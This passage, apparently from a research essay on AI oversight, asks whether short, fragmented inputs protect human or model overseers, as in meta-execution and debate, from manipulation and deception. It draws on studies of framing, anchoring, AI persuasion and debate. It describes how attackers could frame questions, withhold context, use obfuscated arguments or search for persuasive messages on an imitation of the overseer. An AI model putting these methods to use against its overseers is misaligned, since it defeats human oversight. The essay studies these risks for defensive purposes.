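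One explanation for the gap is that the word "welfare" reminds people of waste and of recipients who don't deserve help. Truthout puts more weight on race, because white Americans' negative attitudes towards black people are strongly linked to the term. Either way, the word calls up beliefs that the respondent already holds, and it can call up many of them without making the question longer.

Other swaps that look just as promising had no detectable effect. YouGov asked half of its respondents questions about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. *The Effect of Question Wording on Attitudes toward Prenatal Testing and Abortion* reports a test of "fetus" in place of "baby". The researchers thought the more abstract word might change people's answers, especially about abortion, but found no significant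 difference in abortion preferences.

*Gay marriage tends to be more popular than same sex marriage* offers a rule that fits these cases. Minor wording changes often have no measurable effect, but some people will answer differently if the new term makes them recall different information or widens or narrows the issue. "Assistance to the poor" probably does both, while "government assistance" presumably brings to mind the same programmes as "government welfare". The article adds that wording is more likely to affect people who are less interested in an issue and haven't thought about it before, so a well-briefed overseer should be less susceptible.

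An attacker therefore can't count on a synonym to change a verdict, and has to find out which ones do. This takes something like a survey if the overseer is a person. If the overseer is a model that imitates a person, an attacker with access to a copy could test different wordings on it as often as they liked.

### Frames, anchors and passing cues

Psychologists have reported much stranger influences than this, but many of their findings disappear when other researchers repeat the experiments. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated tests of 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Ten effects appeared consistently, one weakly, and two not at all.

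One of the ten was a well-known framing effect. Participants imagined that their country was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the gamble had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In the other, 400 people would die under the first programme, and there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the gamble. The two versions describe the same programmes, but people are more willing to gamble when the results are described as deaths rather than lives saved.

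Klein and colleagues measured each effect with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call a d of about 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The framing effect was 0.60, about half the size reported for the original experiment in 1981, and was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples. The published statistics imply a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the two groups' choices, assuming both programmes had a fair amount of support.

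Anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it, had a still stronger effect. Participants saw either a high or a low number before estimating each of four quantities: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The effects ranged from d = 1.17 for the distance to 2.42 for the babies, and all four appeared in every sample. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a d of 1.17 would mean that the average person who saw the high number guessed higher than 88% of the people who saw the low one. The real estimates were more erratic, so the percentage is only a guide.

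Some of this may be sensible. If you have no idea how many people live in Chicago, a number in the question could be a useful hint. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge explain why the effect was stronger in some samples than in others. Someone who knows the height of Everest can ignore the hint, but meta-execution deliberately gives each copy questions about things it can't see. A copy that has to judge how plausible [x] is, and reads that an earlier copy said 90%, has little other evidence to use, and a whole-number percentage like this takes less than seven bits.

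The two effects that failed to appear were both cases of priming, in which a cue unrelated to the task is supposed to change what people think afterwards. In one experiment, participants guessed the time of day in four photographs. For half of them, two of the photographs contained an American flag. An earlier study had found that the flag made people's political answers more conservative, with a d of 0.50. In the new experiment, d was 0.03 among the 4,896 people in the American samples. In the other experiment, a faint picture of $100 bills behind the questions was supposed to make people more supportive of the existing social system. The effect was 0.80 in the original study and −0.02 in the new one.

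Those cues were pictures, which an overseer who reads only text would not see. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested several cues that would fit into a text message. They repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, using about half the sample for each finding. In one test, people predicted what share of a new phone's sales would come from their own region. The average prediction was 49.9% for a phone named P97 and 49.0% for a phone named P17, a difference that could easily be chance.

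In both the phone example and the anchoring questions, people see a number and then give an estimate. The number has a very large effect when it seems to be about the answer, but almost none when it is part of a product's name.

The table combines results from the two projects. A negative figure means that the difference went the opposite way from the original finding.

| What differed between the groups | Where it appeared | People | Effect size (d) |
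|---|---|---|---|
| A high or low number before an estimate | The question | 5,284–5,627 | 1.17–2.42 |
| "Belongs to" or "most similar to" | The question | 7,396 | 0.86 |
| Lives saved or lives lost | The options | 6,271 | 0.60 |
| A low or high range of possible answers | The options | 5,899 | 0.49 |
| Which of two related questions came first | The order | 6,276 | 0.30 |
| "Consumers" or "individuals" | The background story | 6,608 | 0.12 |
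| A phone named P97 or P17 | The background story | 6,826 | 0.04 |
| Flags in photographs | An earlier task | 4,896 | 0.03 |
| Banknotes behind the text | The page design | 6,333 | −0.02 |
| A font that is hard to read | The page design | 2,580 | −0.03 |

So the wording of the question seems to matter more than incidental cues, at least among the effects in these projects. Klein and colleagues did not choose their 28 findings at random, and a different selection might look less tidy. Changing the order of two questions, for instance, doesn't always have an effect. People in 2014 were more willing to let North Korean journalists report from their country if they had first been asked whether North Korea should admit their own country's journalists. But an older finding, that relationship satisfaction is more closely tied to life satisfaction when people are asked about their relationship first,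 did not hold up in 2018, when the tie was slightly weaker in that order.

The second row of the table compares two different questions, "which group does this belong to?" and "which group is this most similar to?", so it isn't a framing effect. People sorted objects by a single rule 64% of the time when they read the first question and 44% of the time when they read the second. The result is still a warning for meta-execution, whose copies restate things in their own words, because an honest copy could easily treat the two questions as interchangeable.

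Two more of the 2018 results are relevant to copies that see one piece of a problem at a time. In the first, people buying a vase and a wall hanging could save a few dollars on one of them by going to another branch of the shop. The total bill and the saving were the same in both versions, but 49% would make the trip when the discount was on the cheaper item and 32% when it was on the more expensive one. In the second, people thought a friend who gave them an expensive scarf was more generous than a friend who gave them a cheap coat, although the coat cost more (d = 0.78). Both times, people judged an amount against whatever comparison was at hand. A copy judging whether a security flaw is serious also needs something to compare it with, and a hostile system may be able to supply that.

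All of these are misleading inputs. The failed priming experiments come closer to corruption, because they seemed to show that a cue could shift people's politics without giving them any reason to change their minds. A 2018 replication also found that copying out a story about sabotaging a colleague did not make people want cleaning products more (d = 0.00). These failures are modest evidence for Christiano's side. If people's values moved whenever they glimpsed a flag or a banknote, it would be hard to believe that any set of 10⁸ queries was free of attacks. But the original researchers were looking for mild, temporary shifts, and none of them tried to turn a participant against an employer.

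### What more words add

Ordinary persuasion seems to benefit from many more words than frames and anchors, which need only a few. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about politics. In the main condition, the model tried to persuade the participant of a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

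Some participants instead read a single persuasive message of 200 words. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. By these figures, the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A conversation contains more text and also lets the model respond to what the person says, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of interaction. A low-bandwidth overseer would be largely protected from both effects.

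Even the single message is long by Christiano's standards. At about six bits a word, its 200 words come to about 1,200 bits, twelve times his upper figure of 100.

To see why some conversations were more persuasive than others, the researchers gave the models eight different instructions. The most effective was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Telling the model about the participant's views and background added less than half a point, which is a little reassuring for an overseer whose habits an attacker might know. But an attacker who could rehearse on a model of the overseer would know far more than these systems did.

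Long messages have an advantage partly because they make more claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this more directly while comparing AI systems with skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on average. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

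In one condition, the researchers made the AI systems write at the speed and length of the debaters. Their messages fell from an average of 294 words to 55, and each took 92 seconds to arrive instead of less than one. This reduced the AI systems' effect by 4.2 points and made them only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Unrestricted systems had moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments, so these limits removed only about 30% of the effect.

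The slower pace may partly explain the result. A person who waits a minute and a half for each message has more time to think of objections, and the experiment didn't test length and speed separately. The shorter messages also added up to about 350 words over a conversation, or roughly 2,000 bits.

No one knows what would happen at ten words, because the shortest condition was much longer. The restricted systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation and the unrestricted ones about 37. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A logarithmic curve drawn through the restricted and unrestricted results would predict almost no effect from a conversation with a single claim. But in the 2025 results, the average condition had 5.6 claims and an effect of 9.4 points, so removing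 all but one claim at 0.3 points each would leave about 8 points. Both calculations extrapolate well beyond the conditions tested, and the number of claims may partly reflect other qualities of a good argument.

Participants who changed their views on British politics weren't necessarily misled, since learning a relevant fact may be a good reason to change one's mind. But in the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied.

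The last of the 2026 experiments measured actions. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. People who talked to the AI system gave 21 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. This shows that text can change what people do with their own money, at least when the stakes are low. It is weak evidence about corruption, because donating didn't require participants to betray anyone.

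When the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people they managed to reach. That fading would matter for an election, but it wouldn't help an overseer whose copies each handle one task, because a copy has to stay persuaded only until it sends its reply.

### Searching for the best message

Psychologists usually compare a few human-written versions of a text. An attacker would generate many versions and keep whichever worked best. The testers Christiano proposes would do the same, but for defense.

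Hackenburg and colleagues ran a small search of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, or 20 in the final experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models from Meta's Llama family, this added 2.3 points to the shift in opinion. With the smaller of the two, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the gain was smaller because these models wrote drafts that were too similar.

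This search can be expressed in Christiano's units. Picking one reply out of 12 takes 3.6 bits of selection, and picking one out of 20 takes 4.3. Over seven turns, that comes to about 25 or 30 bits, close to the 26.6 bits at which Christiano feels safe. The match is loose because his measure starts from queries that nobody chose for a harmful purpose, while these drafts were attempts at persuasion from the start, so the full amount of selection was higher. The messages were also much longer than he would allow. Even with those advantages, the extra selection moved people by only a couple of points.

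Limiting length might not stop this kind of search. For the Llama models, the chosen replies contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation than the unselected ones. At 0.3 points per claim, the additional claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest presumably came from better claims or better phrasing, and an attacker can search for those in a ten-word message too.

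How much a larger search would achieve depends on how persuasiveness varies among possible messages. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 100 million messages is about three and a half times as far above the average as the best of 12, and the gain of 2.3 points would grow to about 8. People who worry about short corrupting inputs suspect instead that a few strings work quite differently from all the others, and a search through 12 drafts would almost never find one.

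Searches have found such oddities in images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to a picture, calculated to fool a machine learning model, also shift how people classify the picture, though the effect on machines is far stronger. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels in a picture by amounts nobody would notice, and a short line of text offers nothing comparable. An overseer who reads only text, in a plain font the attacker doesn't control, avoids this kind of attack.

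### What a limit on size would keep out

A limit of 5 to 17 words would exclude nearly everything that made the AI systems in these experiments persuasive, because it would leave room for only one claim where the unrestricted systems made dozens. That supports Christiano's intuition about arguments. The 2026 result also suggests that a looser limit would give little protection, since an overseer who reads 55 words at a time remains open to most of the same persuasion.

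The limit would do much less against frames and anchors. An anchor can be a single number, and the decisive difference in the disease problem is between "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die", which are five and four words long. People's choices differed by more than 25 percentage points between those two wordings, whereas a 200-word argument about politics moved average agreement by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. These figures can't be compared directly, because they measure different things and people are probably more attached to their politics than to an imaginary disease programme. But there is no sign that shortening a text weakens its framing. Shortening may even strengthen it, because a longer description could state both how many people live and how many die.

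In the surveys, however, most changes of wording had little effect, so a group whose cooperating members choose the words would not accidentally choose a strong frame for every question.

None of these studies tested an overseer like Christiano's. They measured the judgments of survey respondents, students, volunteers and paid online participants. The only elite experts were the debaters, who were doing the persuading. Knowledge may help. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and knowing about an issue isn't the same as being warned about manipulation.

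None of these experiments combined tiny inputs with a powerful search, either. The wording experiments changed only a few words, but people chose those words by hand and placed them in a longer text. The one search over text chose from at most 20 drafts, with no tight limit on message length. A proper test would brief a group of careful researchers on every trick their colleagues could think of and give them a task to do for a user. A strong AI system would then choose messages of 25 to 100 bits to send them, after millions of trials on a model trained to imitate the same researchers. The experimenters would have to count wrong answers separately from signs that a researcher had stopped trying to help the user, because wrong answers could be common even if every researcher kept trying to help.

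## Whether judges who see only fragments can detect deception

A ten-word limit shields a judge from most persuasion, but it can also hide the evidence that would expose a lie. A judge who sees only "The drug cut deaths by a third" may take it as good news, unaware that the patients were mice, because that fact is in the next sentence. Dai argued that people can apply much of their knowledge only when they see the whole input, and catching a lie may often depend on such knowledge. If so, a group whose members each see a fragment could resist manipulation but still be easily deceived.

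### Judging an argument one step at a time

The experiment that comes closest to Christiano's proposal used film reviews. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a case for it from smaller claims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

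Each judge saw only part of the argument, and not the review itself. Some read the main claim and the smaller claims, and said how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others read one of the smaller claims with the quotes for and against it. The limit on what a judge saw was 400 to 600 characters, depending on the step. English carries roughly one bit per character, so these limits are roughly four to six times the 100 bits at which Christiano already feels unsafe.

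At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. This rule makes lying harder, because one bad step is enough to reject the whole argument, but it also makes honest arguments harder to pass. If judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in ten, an honest argument with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

People who saw a claim with no evidence guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the group accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. This looks promising because nobody in the group had read the review, but Saunders and his colleagues chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Under the best rule, a step failed if almost any judge put its probability below 23%. When they used the median judgment and required 75% instead, accuracy fell to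 55%.

They then examined the group's mistakes under a less extreme rule, which let nine false claims through. In eight of the nine, the judges didn't notice that part of the claim had no evidence. Eight contained a step that was too complicated for one judge, and seven had both problems.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one of them had finished college, but the second expert couldn't fit enough of this into 200 characters. In some cases a 300-character quote would have been enough, but in others the correction was scattered across a review of about 5,000 characters.

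Another argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out that a piece of evidence was missing, because they could reply only with quotes.

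Seeing only small pieces also made true claims harder to recognize. The group rejected 12 true claims under the same rule, six of them at least partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. In one review, the critic never said in any single sentence that they liked the film, but a reader of the whole paragraph would know it from how warmly they described the scenes.

Ought warns against generalising from these results. Its own staff wrote the claims and picked ones that suited short arguments, and some participants judged more than one step of the same argument. The judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average probability above 50% even when the claim was false.

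### Asking questions without reading the text

A judge who suspects that something is missing could ask for it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an earlier game in which judges could do this. The judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and one to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Nobody could fake a quote or its position in the review.

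Each question started a new game, in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. That judge could ask further questions, each starting another game, until a judge decided without asking any. Ought had hoped that players would learn good ways to question the experts with practice, but the players mostly found tricks that suited music reviews and these particular rules. Ought gave no accuracy figure and said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

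The trees of questions also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought responded with a shorter version in which the two experts agreed to pursue only one branch of the tree and to accept each other's answers on the rest.

### Letting an opponent choose the fragment

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already proposed debate, a method that also follows a single branch. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

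Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. Alice states the value at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains her mistake. They repeat this on the disputed half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge only has to check that one. Ought's judges had to approve every step of an argument, but here an opponent who has examined the whole calculation chooses which step the judge checks.

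Irving and colleagues also designed a game in which the final fragment is one pixel. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't. Both may say whatever they like, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until he and Alice predict different colours for the same pixel, which Alice then reveals.

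A judge at this stage is very hard to persuade. The judge compares a pixel's colour with what each debater predicted. In an ordinary digital photograph, that colour takes 24 bits, just under the 26.6 at which Christiano feels safe. The pixel's position, which the debaters choose, adds about 20 more in a one-megapixel image, but they can't threaten or flatter anyone with a colour and a pair of coordinates.

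According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, the honest player tended to win when staff played informally. The staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information so that the liar had time to make up details. Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment for later.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with machines, using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those were bright pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the games.

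These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. In a version where the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge chose any wrong one, the judge was right 74.4% of the time. That is the fairer comparison with 59.4%, and the judge still did better with debate. Both programs could also test their moves on the actual judge thousands of times before each turn. This let the liar rehearse its deception, but the honest program had the same advantage and usually won.

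### What must hold for one pixel to settle the matter

The pixel shown to the judge has to be genuine. Software can guarantee this for a stored photograph, as it can for a quote from a document. Irving and colleagues give the counterexample of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where it would be useless to debate heads or tails. Whether a company's plan will work in five years is closer to the coin than to the photograph.

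The players must also be able to show the kind of evidence that would refute the lie. The digit classifier was easiest to fool into seeing an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a 5 isn't an 8, a player needs to show a dark spot where the 8 would have a stroke. The expert had the same difficulty with the Chinese film, because replying only with quotes made it impossible to point out an absence.

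A green pixel proves that Bob was wrong about something, but not that the photograph shows a cat. The judge also has to see why the rest of Bob's story depended on the pixel. To do that, the judge must follow the conversation, which contains far more than 44 bits and gives Bob many chances to be persuasive. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can understand only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. They suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes, although such judges are still powerful in theory.

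They also discuss the danger that an AI system will manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so statements should be short enough that an attack takes several. The opponent can then win by exposing the attempt between statements. This doesn't help if the attack works before the opponent replies.

Someone also has to find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest debater can't produce a simple, concise rebuttal. The halving procedure fails if Bob knows that Alice's result is wrong but can't tell which half contains the mistake.

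Some deceptions can't be detected in any single fragment. Suppose a forecast depends on 20 coin tosses, and Alice reports 20 heads. Each toss could easily have come up heads, so a judge who examines only one has no reason to object, but the chance of getting 20 heads is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for simulations that contain random steps, but they had no general solution.

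### Stories the judge could not read

Researchers have since tested people as judges, usually by giving debaters a text that the judge can't read properly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read a story and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a question about it, backed by up to three quotes. Then 194 online workers, who could open the story for only 90 seconds, chose between the two answers.

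Workers did worst when they had only the story, and best when they also had the writers' quotes. Adding the arguments didn't clearly help. The writers hadn't seen each other's work, so they couldn't point out flaws in each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, but people still performed about as well without the arguments as with them.

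In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with questions from the same collection: debate made their judges more accurate. These judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended. Michael and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier trials to the length of the debates, the judges' questions and the larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges. All three changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

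Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that non-expert judges answered up to 88% of reading questions correctly with the help of debates between language models. They also found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging if both sides become more persuasive at the same rate.

These results apply to judges who know little about a story and have no reason to care who is right, but an overseer will often have an opinion already.

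### Judges who start out biased

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to copies of GPT-4o. In half of the sessions, two copies argued opposite sides. In the rest, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct in about half of those sessions.

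Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. The average change with one adviser was small because a great deal of movement in both directions mostly cancelled out.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
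| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The adviser was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, winning over three-quarters of the judges who had been wrong. But it also persuaded half of the judges who had answered correctly to change their answers. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

Adding an opponent prevented much of this harm for the mainstream judges, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics' answers changed in much the same way in debates as with one adviser, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could easily be due to chance.

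*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered obscure topics in science and technology, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic they judged. No judge had access to a source text. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words per side, so judges read at most 600 words.

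Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But a coin toss would score 50%, and the 57.6% figure fits 53 right answers out of 92, which is too few to rule out guessing. Judges who felt sure were more reliable. In a larger pool of debate judgments, those made with at least 85% confidence were right three-quarters of the time, though they made up only 28% of the total.

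Christiano's copies would usually be models that imitate a person, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped model judges less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models weren't trained to imitate a particular careful person, so the result may not carry over to Christiano's copies.

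### Persuasion or missing context

A judge may reach a wrong verdict because the input was too persuasive or because it left out a fact that would have changed the verdict. Shorter inputs should make the first kind of error less likely and the second more likely, so it matters which is more common.

Ought's experiment with film reviews suggests that the judges were misled by missing facts. They saw quotes of only a few words about films, which put no pressure on anyone. They went wrong mainly because they didn't notice gaps or couldn't see the surrounding text. Someone arguing for a false claim had picked the supporting quotes, but deceived the judges more through selection than through eloquence.

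The single-turn trial by Parrish and colleagues best separates the two causes, because it added evidence and arguments in different steps. Evidence improved judges' accuracy, while arguments made no clear difference. The result for arguments is ambiguous, since average accuracy would also stay the same if good arguments corrected as many judges as bad ones misled. But judges who said they had ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they had read them, which fits the simpler explanation that the arguments had little influence.

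In the COVID-19 trial, the wrong adviser plainly influenced the judges, but it supplied evidence as well as persuasion. Two language models rated the conversations as containing many appeals to conflicting evidence and few to emotion or personal rapport. The adviser could cite studies that supported its side and leave out the rest. Harmful changes among mainstream judges fell sharply when an opponent took part, which suggests that missing evidence caused much of the damage. This agrees with the earlier finding that judges often went wrong because an adviser had obscured the evidence.

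A judge who sees only fragments might also accept a selective account out of deference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI system if they believe it knows more than they do. Someone who has read ten words of a report will believe, usually correctly, that anyone who has read the rest knows more.

None of these trials kept the deception the same while varying only how much of the text the judge could see, and the smallest inputs were several hundred characters. The trials also measured honest mistakes and did not check whether a judge had stopped trying to find the truth, so they provide little evidence about corruption.

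Ought has suggested a way to restore some context without making anyone read more. A copy that suspects a problem could request a pointer to the record of all the group's questions and answers, then have other copies look for suspicious patterns in it. In the financial report example, one of them might ask how many of the figures removed at step 212 were unfavourable. But a copy has to think of that question, and Ought expects reasoning about a large record in small pieces to be difficult for the same reasons as any other complex problem. If the group isn't already good at working from fragments, it may not find what it missed by reviewing its own work in fragments.

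## Whether shared errors on short questions can be cancelled

Short questions can mislead an honest overseer through their wording or what they leave out. A group could still be safe if it corrected the resulting mistakes. It could put each question to more judges, reword questions at random, train the overseer against known biases, or test questions before using them.

### More judges and more wordings

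In the earlier example, copies answer a yes/no question correctly 75% of the time under one wording and 35% under an equivalent one. If 101 independent judges vote on the question and all read the better wording, the majority is wrong about once in 30 million votes. If an attacker gets them all to read the worse wording, the majority is right only about once in 1,000 votes. Adding judges hurts in the second case, since a single judge would be right 35% of the time and a majority of 11 only 15% of the time.

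A standard formula in statistics, which Anthropic has used to study the mistakes of AI systems, explains why:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average score under the worse wording is 0.35. The bias is the shortfall from a perfect score, 0.65, and its square is 0.42. The variance, which measures how much the judges differ from one another, is 0.23. Averaging 101 independent answers reduces the variance to about 0.002 but leaves the squared bias at 0.42.

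Random rewording reduces the bias. If each judge gets one of the two wordings at random, with equal chance, judges answer correctly 55% of the time on average, and the majority is right about 86% of the time. The attacker no longer gains anything by choosing the wording. Extra judges also help again, and with 501 the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

But the group needs wordings that really differ. A copy that rephrases "leaves one of the 20 holes open" may well write "one hole remains", which keeps the same frame. If nine out of ten rewordings keep the harmful frame, the judges' average accuracy falls to 39%, and 101 judges reach the right verdict only about 1% of the time. The copies don't know which feature of the wording causes the harm, so they can't be sure to change it.

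### When every wording shares the bias

Some questions mislead people whatever the wording. Suppose someone pays $110 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $100 dearer than the ball. When asked for the ball's price, most people think of $10, which would make the bat $110 and the total $120. The right answer is $5. Replacing the bat and ball with a laptop and its case doesn't help, because people are still tempted to subtract $100 from $110. If each judge had a 40% chance of answering correctly whatever the objects were, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 2% of the time.

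*A Bat and Ball made me Sad* describes an extreme version of the question, from a set of 59 studies by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick with 72,310 participants. The question stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5, but 23% did not give the correct answer. Some of them were probably not reading carefully, so the figure doesn't measure the strength of the intuition alone.

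An opinion that all the judges already hold can lead them to the same error, just as a sum with a tempting wrong answer can. *Confirmation bias* treats such biases as a source of systematic error in human oversight.

Christiano's measures for intuitions that nobody can break down give mixed results here. Varying the details doesn't help with the bat-and-ball problem. Looking for reasons to distrust the answer works well, because a copy can add the two prices and see that they come to $120. But this requires a check that doesn't depend on the faulty intuition, and a question about whether a plan is wise may not have one.

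Christiano also suggests treating the reaction as one piece of evidence, but the group must then decide how much weight to give a vote. Suppose 60 judges say yes and 41 say no. If the judges are independent and each is right 75% of the time, each extra yes vote triples the odds in favour of yes, so the 19 extra votes multiply the odds by more than a billion. If the result instead reflects one intuition that all the judges share, and that intuition is right 75% of the time, the group should only triple the odds. The right weight depends on how closely the judges' errors are related, which the group can't determine from the vote.

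*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts this kind of problem when AI systems take over research on AI safety. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper warns that debate and similar methods may fail there because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Giving judges both descriptions

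The group could give every judge both wordings instead of choosing one at random. Peng, He and colleagues (2013) tried this in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* with first-year medical students in China, 404 of whom gave valid responses. The students compared two cancer treatments. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 50 survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiotherapy, all survived the treatment but only 20 were alive after five years. Some students read how many patients lived, some read how many died, and some read both. They answered on a scale from 1 (certain to pick radiotherapy) to 6 (certain to pick surgery).

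| What the students read | Average when advising a patient | Average when choosing for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| How many lived | 3.41 | 2.64 |
| How many lived and how many died | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| How many died | 2.16 | 2.28 |

If the two descriptions had cancelled out, students who advised a patient after reading both would have averaged about 2.8. Their average was closer to that of the students who read only about survivors, and did not differ from it by a statistically significant amount. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes an experiment with a similar pattern. People who read a negative description found the more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did people who read a positive or a mixed one.

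Wording had no significant effect on students who chose for themselves. An overseer is more like the adviser, since it makes judgments on a user's behalf. But Peng and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the effect of wording differed between the two roles, so this part of the result is uncertain.

Showing both descriptions would stop an attacker from getting the verdict that comes from reading only about deaths. Nobody can say whether the new verdict is more accurate, because the choice between a risky operation and a shorter life has no correct answer. Including both descriptions can add little length, as in "closes 19 of the 20 holes and leaves one open", which is ten words. But a copy can work out the missing half of a number much more easily than the missing half of an emotional tone.

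### Training the overseer

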